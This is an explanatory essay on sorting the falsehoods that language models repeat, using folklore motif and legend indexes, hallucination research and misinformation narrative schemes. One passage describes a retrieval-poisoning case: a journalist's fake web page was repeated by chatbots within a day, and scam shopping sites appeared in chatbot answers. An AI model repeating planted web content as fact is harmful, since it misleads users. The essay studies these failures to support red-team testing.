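# Using folklore and rumor research to classify the falsehoods that language models repeat

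## Recurring falsehoods and other kinds of model error

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. They sometimes state falsehoods, some of which are older than the models, such as that cracking your knuckles leads to arthritis or that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. Folklorists have long indexed such stories by motif (a small element that recurs in many stories) and by type (a whole recurring plot), and psychologists have studied how rumors change as people pass them on. Could researchers use the same methods to catalogue what models get wrong?

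Rumors are repetitive. In *New Election, Same Old Story*, Prochaska, Bayar and colleagues (2026) collected 590 rumors about the American elections of 2020 and 2022, kept 568, and coded each for its recurring elements: an actor, an action, an object, and sometimes a setting or a proposed remedy. In Detroit in November 2020, for example, a witness filmed a man unloading a black case from a van outside a vote-counting site early in the morning. The case held a newscaster's camera equipment, but a rumor spread that it held fake ballots. Rumors about suitcases of ballots returned in 2022, in 2024 and in the 2026 primaries. However, people spread these rumors on Twitter, and language models come to produce falsehoods in a different way.

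### How a model learns and retrieves text

Developers begin with the pretraining corpus, an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. They clean it, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful material, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts. At each point in the corpus, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the word that came next more probable. After an immense number of these adjustments, the developers have a base model, whose output resembles the text it learned from.

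The penalty at each step of this procedure depends only on the probability the model gave to the words people wrote, not on whether the sentence is true. If mentions of a broken mirror in the corpus are often followed by "seven years of bad luck," a model that predicts those words scores well.

In post-training, developers train the base model further on examples of good responses, then reward some of its outputs and penalize others, often using human ratings. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that this reduces some copied errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A base model can therefore repeat a myth that the chatbot made from it denies.

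Many chatbots also search the web. Software around the model runs a query and adds text from the resulting pages to the model's input, next to the user's question. This doesn't change the model's weights. The model continues from a longer text, some of it written after training ended.

### Recurring and imitative falsehoods

A recurring falsehood is a false claim or story that people already circulate and that models produce repeatedly, across prompts, runs or different models. Both conditions are necessary. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and two other chatbots did no better. The correct answer is 1. Models repeat this error, but it is not a recurring falsehood because people don't circulate it. It probably occurs because models process text in chunks larger than single letters. A widely told legend that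 every model debunks is also excluded, because models don't repeat it as true.

How many falsehoods pass both tests today depends on the product. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested chatbots and search engines on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. In the same week the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about false claims then circulating online, both before and after Full Fact published articles on them. So there are still falsehoods to catalogue, but an entry can go out of date when a company updates its model.

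Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" in *TruthfulQA*, along with a set of test questions built around popular misconceptions. An imitative falsehood is a false answer that a model gives because people often wrote it in the text the model learned from. Formally, it is a false answer with high likelihood on the training distribution, the range of text from which the corpus is sampled. Lin and colleagues contrast it with bad arithmetic. When asked for 1241 × 123, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14812; the correct product is 152,643. A model that learned more from its corpus would make fewer such mistakes, but it would also get better at reproducing people's false claims. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 replied only that you smash a mirror, a larger one said that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces,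 and the largest said that you would have seven years of bad luck.

The cause of an error can't be determined from a single wrong answer, so Lin and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. They paraphrased their questions, and the models' truthfulness hardly changed, which suggests that odd phrasing did not cause the errors. They also changed one to three words in each question, which kept its form but turned it into plain trivia. Larger models did better than smaller ones on the altered questions but generally worse on the originals. Lin and colleagues concede that these results don't rule out subtler weaknesses involving meaning rather than form.

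Imitative and recurring falsehoods overlap but are not the same. Calling a falsehood imitative makes a claim about its cause, while anyone can check whether it recurs by asking chatbots. A rumor that started last week can recur across chatbots through web search even though it was not in any model's training data.

### Errors with other origins

Most existing taxonomies of model error have no separate category for recurring falsehoods. They sort "hallucinations", the usual word for plausible falsehoods in model output, by what the output contradicts. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, separates text that conflicts with world knowledge from text that conflicts with the prompt or with earlier output. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the Great Wall myth under "incorrect facts", along with a mistake by Google's Bard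 chatbot about which telescope first photographed a planet outside the solar system. Of these two examples, only the Great Wall myth has a long history of being passed from person to person.

Some errors are invented details with no human source. Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Three products asked for the title of his dissertation each gave a different wrong answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature* in 2024, calls such answers confabulations because they are both wrong and arbitrary, changing with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The paper separates them from consistent errors that a model has learned from common misconceptions, and describes using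 one word for both as unhelpful. For a catalogue of recurring falsehoods, this distinction matters more than the one between errors about the world and errors about the prompt.

A model can also copy a falsehood from a page it has just retrieved. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a web page ranking himself first among hot-dog-eating technology reporters, citing a championship that does not exist. In an article republished by the Namibian Sun, he wrote that Google's Gemini and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, although Claude was not. His page was the only one on the subject, so there was no rumor to index. Commercial fraud exploits the same weakness. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test with questions about some 151 brands, in which risky shopping sites appeared in 15 percent of answers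 from Perplexity, 8 percent from ChatGPT and 4 percent from Gemini.

Finally, the user may supply the falsehood. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) gives the example "When did the government admit the cover-up?" A model that replies with a year treats the cover-up as real, though only the question mentions it. This error is the hardest of the three to distinguish from imitation. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow. The question falsely presupposes that such rules exist, and GPT-3 answered with the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction, which came from its training corpus.

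### Facts seen once and falsehoods seen often

The contrast between invented details and recurring falsehoods has some mathematics behind it. Kalai and colleagues consider a corpus of N questions with their answers, all about arbitrary facts like birthdays, where knowing one answer gives no help with the next. They assume that the corpus contains no errors at all. A question is a singleton if the corpus answers it exactly once, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, a base model's error rate obeys

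error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text. If the singleton rate is 20% and N is a billion, the two middle terms subtract about half a percentage point each, and the model must err at a rate of roughly 19% minus δ.

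The idea goes back to an estimator by Alan Turing. The share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once estimates the chance that the next draw will be something new. So if many birthdays appear only once in a corpus, for example in an obituary, many others are missing from it. A base model that is asked for a missing birthday and does not abstain has to spread its probability over 365 dates.

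Repetition removes this pressure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues observe in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that models rarely get a country's capital wrong because capitals appear so often in the corpus. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, had found no statistical reason for pretraining to produce such errors on facts that tend to appear more than once. Rarity explains much invention but not all of it. Books and articles usually get several mentions online, yet models have been notorious for inventing references to them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is just a poor way to store a list of titles.

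A recurring falsehood, by contrast, may appear in the corpus thousands of times. The bound assumes a corpus free of errors, so it cannot explain such a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues discuss copied misconceptions in a short passage headed "garbage in, garbage out" but do not analyze them formally.

Remedies for invented falsehoods may not work on repeated ones either. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), by Miao and Kearns, reduces hallucination by concentrating a model's probability on facts it has learned well. A myth that the corpus repeats often enough is presumably well learned too. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors, but a model that said both times that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck would not abstain. When the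 University of Oxford (2024) announced the semantic entropy method, Farquhar, one of the researchers who developed it, likewise acknowledged that it will not catch mistakes a model makes consistently.

Recurring falsehoods and one-off inventions need different catalogues. A list of invented birthdays is of little use, because the model will invent a different one on the next run. The same kinds of question keep producing inventions, so a catalogue of inventions should list subjects that the training corpus covers thinly. Recurring falsehoods repeat the same content, so their catalogue can list the stories and their variants. Its compilers can collect entries from fact-checkers and folklore archives before any model has produced them.

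### What a useful catalogue has to do

The most likely users of such a catalogue are red teams. The 2023 American executive order on AI, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defines red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". Drawing on their experience at Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues warn in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that red teaming is not the same as safety benchmarking. A benchmark puts a fixed set of questions to every model, while a red team also looks for failures that nobody has written down. Knowing which stories circulate would help with that search, but testers often lack this knowledge. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that most company employees who do this work have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural or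 historical matters.

A useful catalogue has to group variants. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* argues that deleting particular false statements from the training data leaves the underlying patterns in place, and a catalogue with a separate entry for every wording would miss those patterns too. Groups can also be too broad. Nearly all the rumors that Prochaska and colleagues collected share one plot, in which an election goes wrong or somebody rigs it. A single heading for that plot would cover almost the whole collection, so they coded the smaller elements.

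Coders working separately have to apply the catalogue in the same way. Without a rule, one careful coder may file the Detroit rumor under smuggled objects and another under corrupt officials, and any count of which legends models repeat will then depend on who did the filing. Coders must also agree that a claim is false. An outside checker who reviewed 100 of Lin and colleagues' questions disagreed with their answers on 7% of them, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of this was the checker's own error.

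The catalogue should also predict failures on new variants, which is a more demanding requirement. If a model has repeated three versions of a legend, the legend's entry should give testers reason to expect that the model will repeat an untested fourth, and stronger reason than they would have for a new falsehood of similar form. Folktale research has done something similar. *Large language models for folktale type automation based on motifs* (2025) grouped *Cinderella* tales by their motifs and matched Slovenian versions, most of them previously unclassified, to the groups formed by tales from elsewhere. But recognizing where a new variant belongs is easier than predicting what a model will do with it. Prochaska and colleagues also present prediction as a future use of their scheme.

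Lastly, a catalogue has to show testers what they haven't tested. If a team runs 200 prompts about vaccines and none about contaminated food, a list of the failures it found won't reveal the gap. The team has to set the headings before testing starts, so that it can see which ones are empty. The headings also have to fit the falsehoods now in circulation, which could be a problem for anyone who borrows an existing index. *Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights* (2026) notes that the construction of motif indexes peaked in the first half of the twentieth century. An index that old is unlikely to have a heading for mail-in ballots.

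## How folklorists index motifs, tale types and legends

By the end of the nineteenth century, collectors had filled the archives of northern Europe with folktales, many of them the same story from different tellers. Scholars who wanted to compare all the versions of a story had no quick way to find them. In 1910 the Finnish folklorist Antti Aarne published a numbered list of plots that archivists could use to classify their texts. The American folklorist Stith Thompson enlarged the list in 1928 and 1961, and also compiled a separate index of the smaller elements that appear in many plots. Folklorists still use the two together.

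### Motifs, types, variants and legends

In *The Folktale* (1946), Thompson defined a motif as the smallest element in a tale that has "a power to persist in tradition". To persist, it must be unusual or striking, so a cruel stepmother is a motif but an ordinary mother is not. Most motifs are single incidents, though some are characters, objects or customs. A tale type is a whole traditional tale that makes sense on its own, whether it contains one motif or many.

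Cinderella is type 510A. Her stepmother and stepsisters mistreat her, a supernatural helper gives her beautiful clothes, and a prince falls in love with her at a ball. She has to leave early and loses a shoe, and the prince finds her by looking for the woman whose foot it fits. These are five of the motifs in the type, with the chapters of Thompson's index to which they belong:

| Number | Motif | Chapter |
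| --- | --- | --- |
| S31 | Cruel stepmother | Unnatural cruelty |
| D1050.1 | Clothes produced by magic | Magic |
| C761.3 | Taboo on staying too long at the ball | Taboo |
| H36.1 | Slipper test | Tests |
| K1911.3.3.1 | False bride's mutilated feet | Deceptions |

Snow White shares the cruel stepmother motif with Cinderella, but folklorists give it a different type number because its plot is different. Two versions of Cinderella can differ in their motifs and still belong to one type, and folklorists call such versions variants. In Charles Perrault's French version of 1697, a fairy godmother provides the clothes, the slipper is glass, and nobody cuts her foot. In the Brothers Grimm's German version, the clothes come from a tree on the mother's grave, the slipper is gold, and one stepsister cuts off her toe and the other part of her heel to get it on.

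A theme is more abstract than a motif or a type. Cinderella is partly about jealousy within a family, but so are many tales with different plots, so sorting by jealousy would not bring the versions of Cinderella together. Genre is the kind of story and the way people tell it, such as a fairy tale, a fable, a joke or a legend. A legend is a story that people tell as true or possibly true about a real place or time. The anthropologist William Bascom, in *The Forms of Folklore* (1965), separated legends from folktales by whether the teller and the audience regard the story as fact or fiction. By that test, the same plot can be a legend in one village and a joke in another.

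The German folklorist Hans-Jörg Uther (2024), in *Introduction to the Revised and Supplemented Edition*, concedes that no clear line can be drawn between motifs and tale types. A motif can be an actor, an object or an incident, or it can combine all three, as when a woman uses a magic gift to change her situation. Anyone indexing rumors will meet this problem early, because many rumors consist of a single incident and could be classified as either a motif or a complete type.

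### Thompson's Motif-Index

The revised edition of Thompson's *Motif-index of folk-literature* (1955) draws on myths, ballads, fables, medieval romances, jest-books and local legends as well as folktales. It divides the motifs into 23 chapters, each with a letter, from A for mythological motifs to Z for miscellaneous ones. Within a chapter, blocks of numbers cover broad subjects. In chapter A, for example, A0 to A99 cover the creator and A600 to A649 cover the creation of the universe, according to Folkmasa's *Motif List*, an online outline of the index.

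Motif numbers use points to mark finer distinctions. In chapter D, on magic, D100 to D199 cover transformations of a man into an animal. D113 covers wild animals of the dog family, D113.1 wolves, and D113.1.1 the werewolf, a man who periodically changes into a wolf. The points separate levels, as in an outline, so D2004.10 comes after D2004.9. A later compiler can therefore add a motif at the end of any level without renumbering the others.

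Thompson did not always keep to this. Many entries in chapter X, on humor, include a note of their old number from the first edition. "The great building" used to be X1033 and is now X1030.1, while X1033 is now the number for a lie about a great bunkhouse. A reader who looks up an old reference to X1033 in the new edition will find the wrong motif.

D2003, the forgotten fiancée, is a fairly typical entry. A young husband visits his old home, breaks a taboo there and forgets his wife, who later reawakens his memory. After this summary, Thompson lists where scholars had found the motif, including six of the Grimms' tales, Icelandic and Korean sources, and several Native American traditions, whose versions he labels as borrowings from Europe. He also refers the reader to two tale types. In type 313 the heroine first helps the hero escape from an ogre, and in type 425 a wife searches for her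 lost husband. Storytellers can use the forgetting episode in either plot.

The entry also cross-references D2004, which lists ways of losing one's memory, and D2006, which lists ways of recovering it. The husband may forget because someone kisses him, he eats something or a dog licks him. His wife may remind him by making magic doves converse or by buying a place in his bed. Thompson gave separate numbers to the event and the means of bringing it about. If a storyteller replaces the kiss with a dog's lick, an archivist can still file the tale under D2003 and record the change under D2004.

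K2110.1, the calumniated wife, belongs to the chapter on deceptions. In this motif, somebody slanders an innocent wife, often to her husband. The *Motif Index of German Secular Narratives*, which applies Thompson's scheme to medieval German literature, gives K2100 to K2199 the heading "False Accusations". Nearby numbers cover specific allegations, such as adultery (K2112) or giving birth to an animal (K2115). The motif occurs in several tale types, including *The Maiden Without Hands*, in which a persecuted heroine loses her hands, marries a king and is then slandered by her enemies.

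False rumors about real people don't fit naturally under K2110.1, because it describes an event inside the story. The audience knows that the wife is innocent because the narrator has told them so, whereas people who spread a false accusation tell the story from the accuser's side. The people who repeated the rumor about the van in Detroit told it as a story about a man who really was smuggling ballots. An indexer who follows the plot would have to file it with stories about cheats or traitors. To file it under false accusations, the indexer would have to investigate what happened in Detroit and classify the findings instead of the story.

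The division of chapter X called "Humor of lies and exaggerations", which runs from X900 to X1899, has a similar problem. It consists mostly of tall tales, which the tellers don't expect anyone to believe. In one, a hunter's gun goes off and kills a bird, which falls on a loose branch, which falls on a bear. In another, a man starts running from a bear in July and escapes by crossing a frozen river in December. There are also jokes about liars. One man says that he killed 99 animals with a single shot, and when somebody asks why he doesn't make it a hundred, he replies indignantly that he would not lie for one pigeon. Thompson has headings for lies about animals, plants, geography and the weather, all subjects of real misinformation. But the claim that the Great Wall is visible from space would not belong under lies about geography, because people make it in earnest.

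### The tale-type index

The list that Aarne began is now the Aarne–Thompson–Uther index, or ATU. It covers, in order, animal tales, tales of magic, religious tales, realistic tales, tales of the stupid ogre, jokes, and formula tales, such as those that add a character at every step. Each entry has a number, a title and a plot summary, with the numbers of the main motifs in brackets. After the summary, the entry gives other types that storytellers often combine with this one, remarks on its age and early sources, and references to collections and regional catalogues. A folklorist with an unfamiliar tale can look up a striking motif in Thompson's index, follow the reference to a type, and compare the tale's whole plot with the summary of that type.

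In his 2004 edition, Uther rewrote all the summaries and added more than 250 types. He kept the existing numbers wherever he could, because a century of regional catalogues used them, but he moved a few types. For example, the tale of the man whose captors let him choose the tree they will hang him from went from number 1587, among the jokes, to 927D, among the realistic tales. Thompson had printed some types in small letters as "irregular". Uther abolished that category because some of these types turned out to date back to Greek or Roman antiquity.

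Uther also required each type in the index to have been recorded among at least three ethnic groups or over a long period. He removed many types that collectors had found in only one group, and left them to the regional catalogues. A catalogue of recurring falsehoods would need a similar rule to keep out stories that one person posted once.

Uther declined to print the number of variants known from each region. Some compilers count versions from magazines and schoolbooks while others count only what they heard from a storyteller, so the totals are not comparable, and stories recently derived from print can inflate them. A long entry in the ATU is poor evidence that a tale was popular, since it may only reflect how actively folklorists collected in that region.

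While planning the revision, Uther listed the unused numbers in the tale-type index and found hardly any in some subject areas (*Classifying folktales*, 2000). Thompson had marked new types with asterisks, up to eight in a row, before he switched to combining letters with asterisks. The index has a more serious limit for rumors, which Uther includes with legends, anecdotes and family histories among the genres that fit it badly. He concludes that these narratives need some other system. Thompson's Motif-Index covers some of them, but only one element at a time.

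### Indexes of stories told as true

The Norwegian folklorist Reidar Christiansen proposed a list of legend types in *The Migratory Legends* (1958) and catalogued the Norwegian variants of each. A migratory legend is one that people tell in many places, each time as something that happened nearby. Christiansen began his numbers at 3000, above the highest in the tale-type index, so that nobody would confuse the two sets of numbers.

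His type 3055, "The Witch That Was Hurt", shows how such a legend differs from a fairy tale. Somebody injures a strange animal, and the next day a woman in the neighborhood has an injury in the same place, which proves that she is a witch. Thompson's index contains a similar motif from India, in which a were-tiger's wounds appear on a man's body. A fairy tale like Cinderella is set in no particular town, so nobody can check its events. But the teller of a witch legend may name a real woman and a real farm, so each variant can contain claims that somebody could investigate, and that could do harm if listeners believed them.

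Ernest Baughman's *Type and Motif-Index of the Folktales of England and North America* (1966) extended Thompson's numbers to material in English. Much of the index is tall tales, and Thompson had already credited Baughman's work throughout his own section on lies. But Baughman also indexed ghost stories and other legends, including "The Vanishing Hitchhiker", numbered E332.3.3.1 in the chapter on the dead. In the legend, a driver picks up a young woman, who disappears from the car on the way. At the address she gave him, he learns that she died some time ago. In 1942 the folklorists Richard Beardsley and Rosalie Hankey compared 79 versions and sorted them into four groups. In one group, the passenger is an old woman who foretells a disaster or the end of a war before she vanishes.

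Jan Harold Brunvand, an American folklorist, popularized the term "urban legend" for legends in modern settings. He published a type index of them in *The Baby Train* (1993), with headings including automobiles, animals, crime, business and government. A fact-checker would recognize many of the plots it lists, such as "The Kentucky Fried Rat", in which a customer discovers that a piece of fried chicken is a rodent. The restaurant and the town vary between tellings.

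Indexes like these suit false claims better than a folktale index does, partly because their compilers chose stories that people believe or at least argue about. Their plots are also closer in length to a rumor. An indexer needs most of the tale to recognize type 510A, but can identify the legend of the rat from a two-sentence account. Brunvand's headings also include companies and governments, which are now the subject of many false stories, whereas folktale indexes have kings and ogres.

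Brunvand's collection was largely American and predates social media, so it doesn't cover everything. His headings also name subjects, so similar plots aren't always grouped together. He classed the vanishing hitchhiker as an automobile legend, while Baughman classed it as a story about the dead, so someone who knew only one index might look in the wrong place in the other.

A further difficulty is that many recurring falsehoods are not stories. "Cracking your knuckles leads to arthritis" has no characters or plot. Folklorists class sayings like this as folk beliefs or superstitions and have catalogued them separately. In the 1960s, Wayland Hand edited a numbered collection of more than 8,000 popular beliefs from North Carolina, sorted by subject, such as birth, the human body and the weather. Several of the best-known test questions for language models, including the one about the broken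 mirror, concern beliefs of this kind, so a catalogue that used only legend types would miss them.

### Dundes's critique and two replies

The American folklorist Alan Dundes considered the motif and tale-type indexes two of the most valuable tools in his profession, but in 1997 he published a severe critique of them. One of his complaints was that the categories overlap. Thompson partly admitted this in a note at X100, "Humor of disability", where he wrote that the whole series of motifs about fools, J1700 to J2799, also belongs there. A person with remarkable hearing is F641 if the story is a marvel and X936 if it is a tall tale. The evil eye has its own number in chapter D, but sickness, insanity and paralysis caused by it each have another number elsewhere in the same chapter. Cross-references help readers find a particular motif, but they don't make a count of motifs reliable.

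Dundes also objected to censorship. Thompson's outline of chapter X skips from X700, humor concerning sex, to X750, jokes about old maids. He left the numbers between them free for obscene motifs, which he regarded as outside the scope of his work. In the tale-type index, he left out many sexual tales and summarized others with little more than the word "obscene". Such omissions are hard to notice, because a reader who finds no entry may conclude that people didn't tell the story. A catalogue of falsehoods could have similar gaps, because many rumors are sexual or insult an ethnic group, and compilers may be reluctant to write them down.

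His third complaint was that Aarne had sorted tales by character instead of plot. Storytellers can tell the same tale about animals or people. In one well-known story, two partners grow crops together, and the clever one offers the other everything above the ground when they plant turnips and everything below it when they plant grain. If the victim is an ogre or the devil, the tale is type 1030, among the tales of the stupid ogre. A tale in which a fox plays a very similar trick on a bear was type 9B, among the animal tales. The Russian scholar Vladimir Propp had made much the same objection in the 1920s. The objection applies well to rumors, in which people often replace one politician, company or minority with another and keep the plot.

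Other critics pointed to regional bias. Thompson himself had said that, strictly speaking, his tale-type index covered only Europe, western Asia and the lands settled by their peoples. Even within Europe, as Uther observed, Thompson neglected tales from the south and east and barely considered those from Austria and Switzerland. The summaries were also biased against women. When variants differed on whether a character was a man or a woman, the summaries tended to give men the respectable roles and women the ignoble ones.

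The 2004 revision fixed much of this. Uther removed duplicate entries, corrected the treatment of women in the summaries and described sexual content openly where Thompson had written "obscene". He added material from parts of Europe that the earlier editions had neglected and gave written sources more weight. But because he kept the old numbers, he also kept the old arrangement, and tales about animals still have their own section. He did not claim to have made the index worldwide. In the 2024 edition, he calls it a shortcoming that the geographical lists often give small ethnic groups their own entries but treat India, with all its languages, as a single unit.

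Yuri Berezkin, a Russian anthropologist, addressed the geographical problem. He and Evgeny Duvakin maintain an online catalogue of folklore and mythology from every inhabited continent, which summarizes tens of thousands of texts and shows in which traditions each motif occurs. When the economists Stelios Michalopoulos and Melanie Meng Xue used the catalogue for their paper *Folklore* (2021), it covered more than 2,500 motifs in nearly a thousand societies. In one motif, the "cosmic hunt", hunters and the animal they are chasing become stars. People have told versions of it in Siberia and North America, and Berezkin uses such distributions to look for traces of ancient migrations.

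Berezkin's catalogue corrects the regional bias better than any revision of the ATU could, because he did not have to fit stories from the Amazon or Siberia into a list of European plots. He can also compare regions motif by motif, although a missing motif may only mean that no collector asked about it. The catalogue is less useful for rumors because Berezkin designed it to study the distant past, so it consists mainly of myths and traditional tales.

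### Why an index entry is not a verdict

Folklorists group stories by plot and plot elements and record where and when people told them, but none of these indexes records whether a story is true. Under motif D113.1.1, the werewolf, Thompson lists a medieval romance, Icelandic sagas and a collection of Danish legends. The romance is fiction, while some of the Danish tellers probably believed in werewolves, but the stories have the same number because they share the motif.

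Folklorists don't use "legend" to mean a false story, as people often do in everyday speech, and some legends are true. Brunvand collected many versions of one about a student who arrives late, copies some problems from the blackboard and solves them, unaware that no one has done so before. This happened to the mathematician George Dantzig in 1939, when he was a student at Berkeley and mistook two unsolved problems in statistics for homework. Some later versions keep this true plot but falsely claim that the problems were on a final exam and that Albert Einstein had failed to solve them.

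A type can include many separate events, only some of which occurred. Americans have long told stories about people who find a mouse in a bottle of Coca-Cola. The sociologist Gary Alan Fine, in *Cokelore and Coke Law* (1979), searched court records and found dozens of lawsuits by customers over this, the earliest from 1914. So a new story about a mouse in a bottle may be a retelling with the names changed, or it may be an accurate report. Its resemblance to a known legend is a reason to check it, but a fact-checker would still have to investigate that particular bottle.

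Even a story that Thompson indexed under lies may have a factual basis. His entry X991, "remarkable rock driller", includes John Henry, the railroad worker of American song who beats a steam drill in a contest and dies from the effort. The historian Scott Reynolds Nelson argued in *Steel Drivin' Man* (2006) that John Henry was a real convict laborer who worked on a railroad tunnel in Virginia. Nelson may be wrong, but Thompson's classification is not evidence against him, because it reflects how people told the story.

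A compiler who borrows legend types for a catalogue of recurring falsehoods therefore has to add a judgment about whether each individual claim is true. If the whole mouse-in-the-bottle type were labeled "false", a tester would mark a model wrong for correctly describing the 1914 case.

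## Classifying false claims by motif and type

A compiler who records a story separately from whether it is true must still decide how much of the story to put in one entry. In September 2024 a rumor spread that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were stealing and eating people's pets. Donald Trump repeated it in a televised presidential debate, although city officials had said they had no credible reports of it. A compiler could enter this rumor as a claim, variant, type or motif, and each choice would group it with different stories.

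### The Springfield rumor at four levels

A claim is one checkable statement with its particular names, places and numbers. In an early example, a resident wrote in a local Facebook group that a friend of her neighbor's daughter had found her lost cat hanging from a branch outside a house where Haitians lived, and that they were carving it up to eat. The neighbor later told NewsGuard that she didn't know the cat's owner, who was an acquaintance of a friend. An entry for this claim covers every rewording that keeps the same cat, town and alleged culprits.

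Fact-checkers work with individual claims because they need statements specific enough for evidence to confirm or refute. In August 2024, police in Canton, Ohio, arrested a woman for killing and eating a cat. She was an American with no known connection to Haiti, but people shared footage of her arrest as proof that Haitian immigrants were eating pets in Springfield, another Ohio city. A catalogue that lists each claim separately can mark the Canton case as true and the Springfield story as unsupported. However, if someone moves the story to a different town, the catalogue will have no entry for the new version.

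A variant is one version of the story, with all the claims in it. The Facebook variant has a single cat and an owner who finds the body. In another, which began with a call to the police, Haitians carry off geese. The debate variant has dogs as well as cats, and identifies the owners only as the people who live there. Entries for variants let a researcher follow the story from the Facebook group to the debate and see which details dropped out, but they don't connect Springfield to any other place.

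Stories in which newcomers steal residents' pets and eat them belong to one type. In a 1982 article, the folklorist Florence Baer described rumors in Stockton, California, that Vietnamese refugees were catching and eating residents' dogs. She linked the rumors to what anthropologists call the image of limited good, the belief that there is only so much of anything worth having, so newcomers can gain only at other people's expense. Roger Mitchell's *The Will to Believe and Anti-Refugee Rumors* (1987) discussed similar rumors about Hmong refugees in Wisconsin.

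The boundary of the type is less clear. Brunvand retold a legend about a couple who take their poodle to a restaurant in Hong Kong and ask the waiter, by gestures, to feed it. The waiter takes it to the kitchen and brings it back cooked. Foreigners turn a pet into food here too, but nobody steals anything and the cause is a misunderstanding, so it is probably a separate type. Grouping by type also discards whatever made the story plausible about a particular group. Some rumors about Haitians mentioned Vodou sacrifice, which would make little sense in a story about Vietnamese refugees.

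The Springfield rumor contains the motif of a person eating an animal that the teller does not regard as food. The poodle legend, "The Kentucky Fried Rat" and the old stories about restaurants that serve cat share this motif. A motif entry therefore covers many more stories than a type entry, but it doesn't record who is to blame. The eater is the villain in the Springfield rumor but the victim in the rat legend.

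Types are probably the best main headings for a catalogue of recurring falsehoods. A type is general enough to cover the same story when it is told about another town, and specific enough to suggest what people will say happened there. Verdicts about truth or falsehood must be recorded for each claim rather than for the type.

### Schemes from misinformation research

Misinformation researchers more often sort claims by narrative, the message that many claims support. The Springfield rumor and a false statistic about immigrant crime both support the narrative that immigrants harm the people they live among, though the statistic has no plot. One plot can also support different narratives. A story about cat meat in a restaurant may warn about immigrants or only about cheap restaurants.

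Four approaches show how much the units of classification can differ. *PolyNarrative* (Nikolaidis, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2025) used human annotators to label news articles about climate change and the war in Ukraine. *DiNaM* (Sosnowski, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2025) used language models to extract narratives from fact-checks. *The Government Spies Using Our Webcams* (Samory and Mitra, 2018) looked for recurring elements in ten years of posts on r/conspiracy, a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. The folklorist Timothy Tangherlini applies his model of how people generate legends to material as different as Danish witch stories and online talk about vaccines.

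| Scheme | Unit | Categories | Agreement between coders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nikolaidis and colleagues | Paragraph of a news article | 21 narratives, divided into 74 sub-narratives | Alpha of 0.571 for narratives, 0.480 for sub-narratives |
| Sosnowski and colleagues | False claim taken from a fact-check | 122 narratives | Kappa of 0.895, but only for sorting the narratives into broad topics |
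| Samory and Mitra | Agent, action and target in the title of a post | 12 "narrative-motifs" and, separately, 33 topics | A program formed the groups, and three raters interpreted them |
| Tangherlini | Characters and things in a story, and the relations between them | No fixed number | Programs extract the relations, with some human supervision |

Kappa and alpha measure how much coders agree beyond chance. Suppose two coders read 100 paragraphs, each finds a certain motif in ten of them, and they give the same answer on 90. Two coders who each picked ten paragraphs at random would agree on about 82, mostly because both would usually answer "no". Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, here (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa and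 Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to more coders, so scores from different studies are only roughly comparable.

Both alphas that Nikolaidis and colleagues obtained are below 0.667, the usual recommended minimum. The categories can't be the only reason for the low agreement, because coders used the same list of narratives about the war for every language, yet alpha was 0.700 for the Bulgarian articles and 0.362 for the Portuguese ones. Many of the disagreements were also small. When two coders chose different sub-narratives, both choices fell within the same narrative 67% of the time.

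Coders often confused "Ukraine is a puppet of the West" with the sub-narrative that the West doesn't care about Ukraine, only about its own interests. The team told them to choose the first when Ukraine was the subject and the second when the West was. A rule like this makes the coding more consistent, but it sorts claims by character instead of plot, as Aarne did when he grouped tales by foxes and ogres. Two paragraphs about the same supposed scheme can therefore get different labels because their grammatical subjects differ.

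Sorting by topic first also produces duplicates. "Hidden plots by secret schemes of powerful groups" appears in both the climate list and the war list, though a folklorist would give it one number. However, the coders could attach several labels to a paragraph, which solves a problem that has long troubled folklorists. Evald Tang Kristensen, who collected the Danish legends that Tangherlini uses, had to put each legend in a single class and apologized to his readers that several would have fitted equally well elsewhere.

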